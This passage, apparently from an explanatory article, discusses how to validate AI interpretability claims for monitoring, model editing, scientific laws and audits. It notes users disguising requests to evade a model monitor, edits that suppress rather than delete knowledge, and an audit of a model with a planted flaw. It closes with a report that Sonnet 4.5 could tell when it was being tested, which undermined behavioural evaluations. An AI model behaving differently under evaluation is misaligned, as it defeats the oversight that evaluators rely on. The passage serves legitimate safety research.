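|---|---|---|
| Monitoring one deployed model | The meaning of the signal when users reword a request | Neurons in a retrained copy |
| Editing one deployed model | The effect of the edit on related prompts | Neurons in a retrained copy |
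| Reusing a tool on new models | The recipe for building it | The neurons or directions it finds |
| Stating a scientific law | The prediction, across seeds and usually model sizes | Which neurons carry out the computation |
| Auditing a model | The conclusion, when another analyst repeats the work | Which of several valid circuits each analyst studies |

For a company that monitors one frozen model, reworded requests are a bigger threat than retraining, because some users will disguise what they are asking for. The company therefore needs to test its monitor on disguised requests as well as on a random sample of ordinary ones.

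An edit can appear to remove knowledge from a model without doing so. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of a well-known study that edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to Rome, so the change had spread to related answers. But Nanda thinks the edit drowned out the old fact instead of deleting it. Later work found that mentioning the tower could lead the edited model to say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. Whether knowledge is deleted or only suppressed matters if a company wants to release a model without knowledge of biological weapons, because someone with full access to the model can undo suppression more easily than they can restore deleted knowledge.

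A scientific law needs the most evidence. If a mechanism appears in all ten seeds of a Pythia model, it could still be missing from as many as 26 per cent of such training runs, because a mechanism present in 74 per cent of runs would appear in all ten about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten seeds can therefore support the claim that the mechanism usually appears, but not that it always does. They also don't show whether it appears in other model families, such as GPT-2.

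An audit depends on agreement between analysts, which Mahale's test for regulatory filings also measures. Auditors can agree without finding the same circuit. In Anthropic's exercise with the planted flaw, the teams could use different methods, and the organisers could check their answers because they knew the flaw. Nobody knows the answer for a real model, so auditors could instead use their explanations to predict how the model will respond to new prompts or interventions, then test those predictions.

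Potts says if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial tests of its behaviour for now, but would also invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. They had already begun to fail for Sonnet 4.5, because the model could tell it was being tested.
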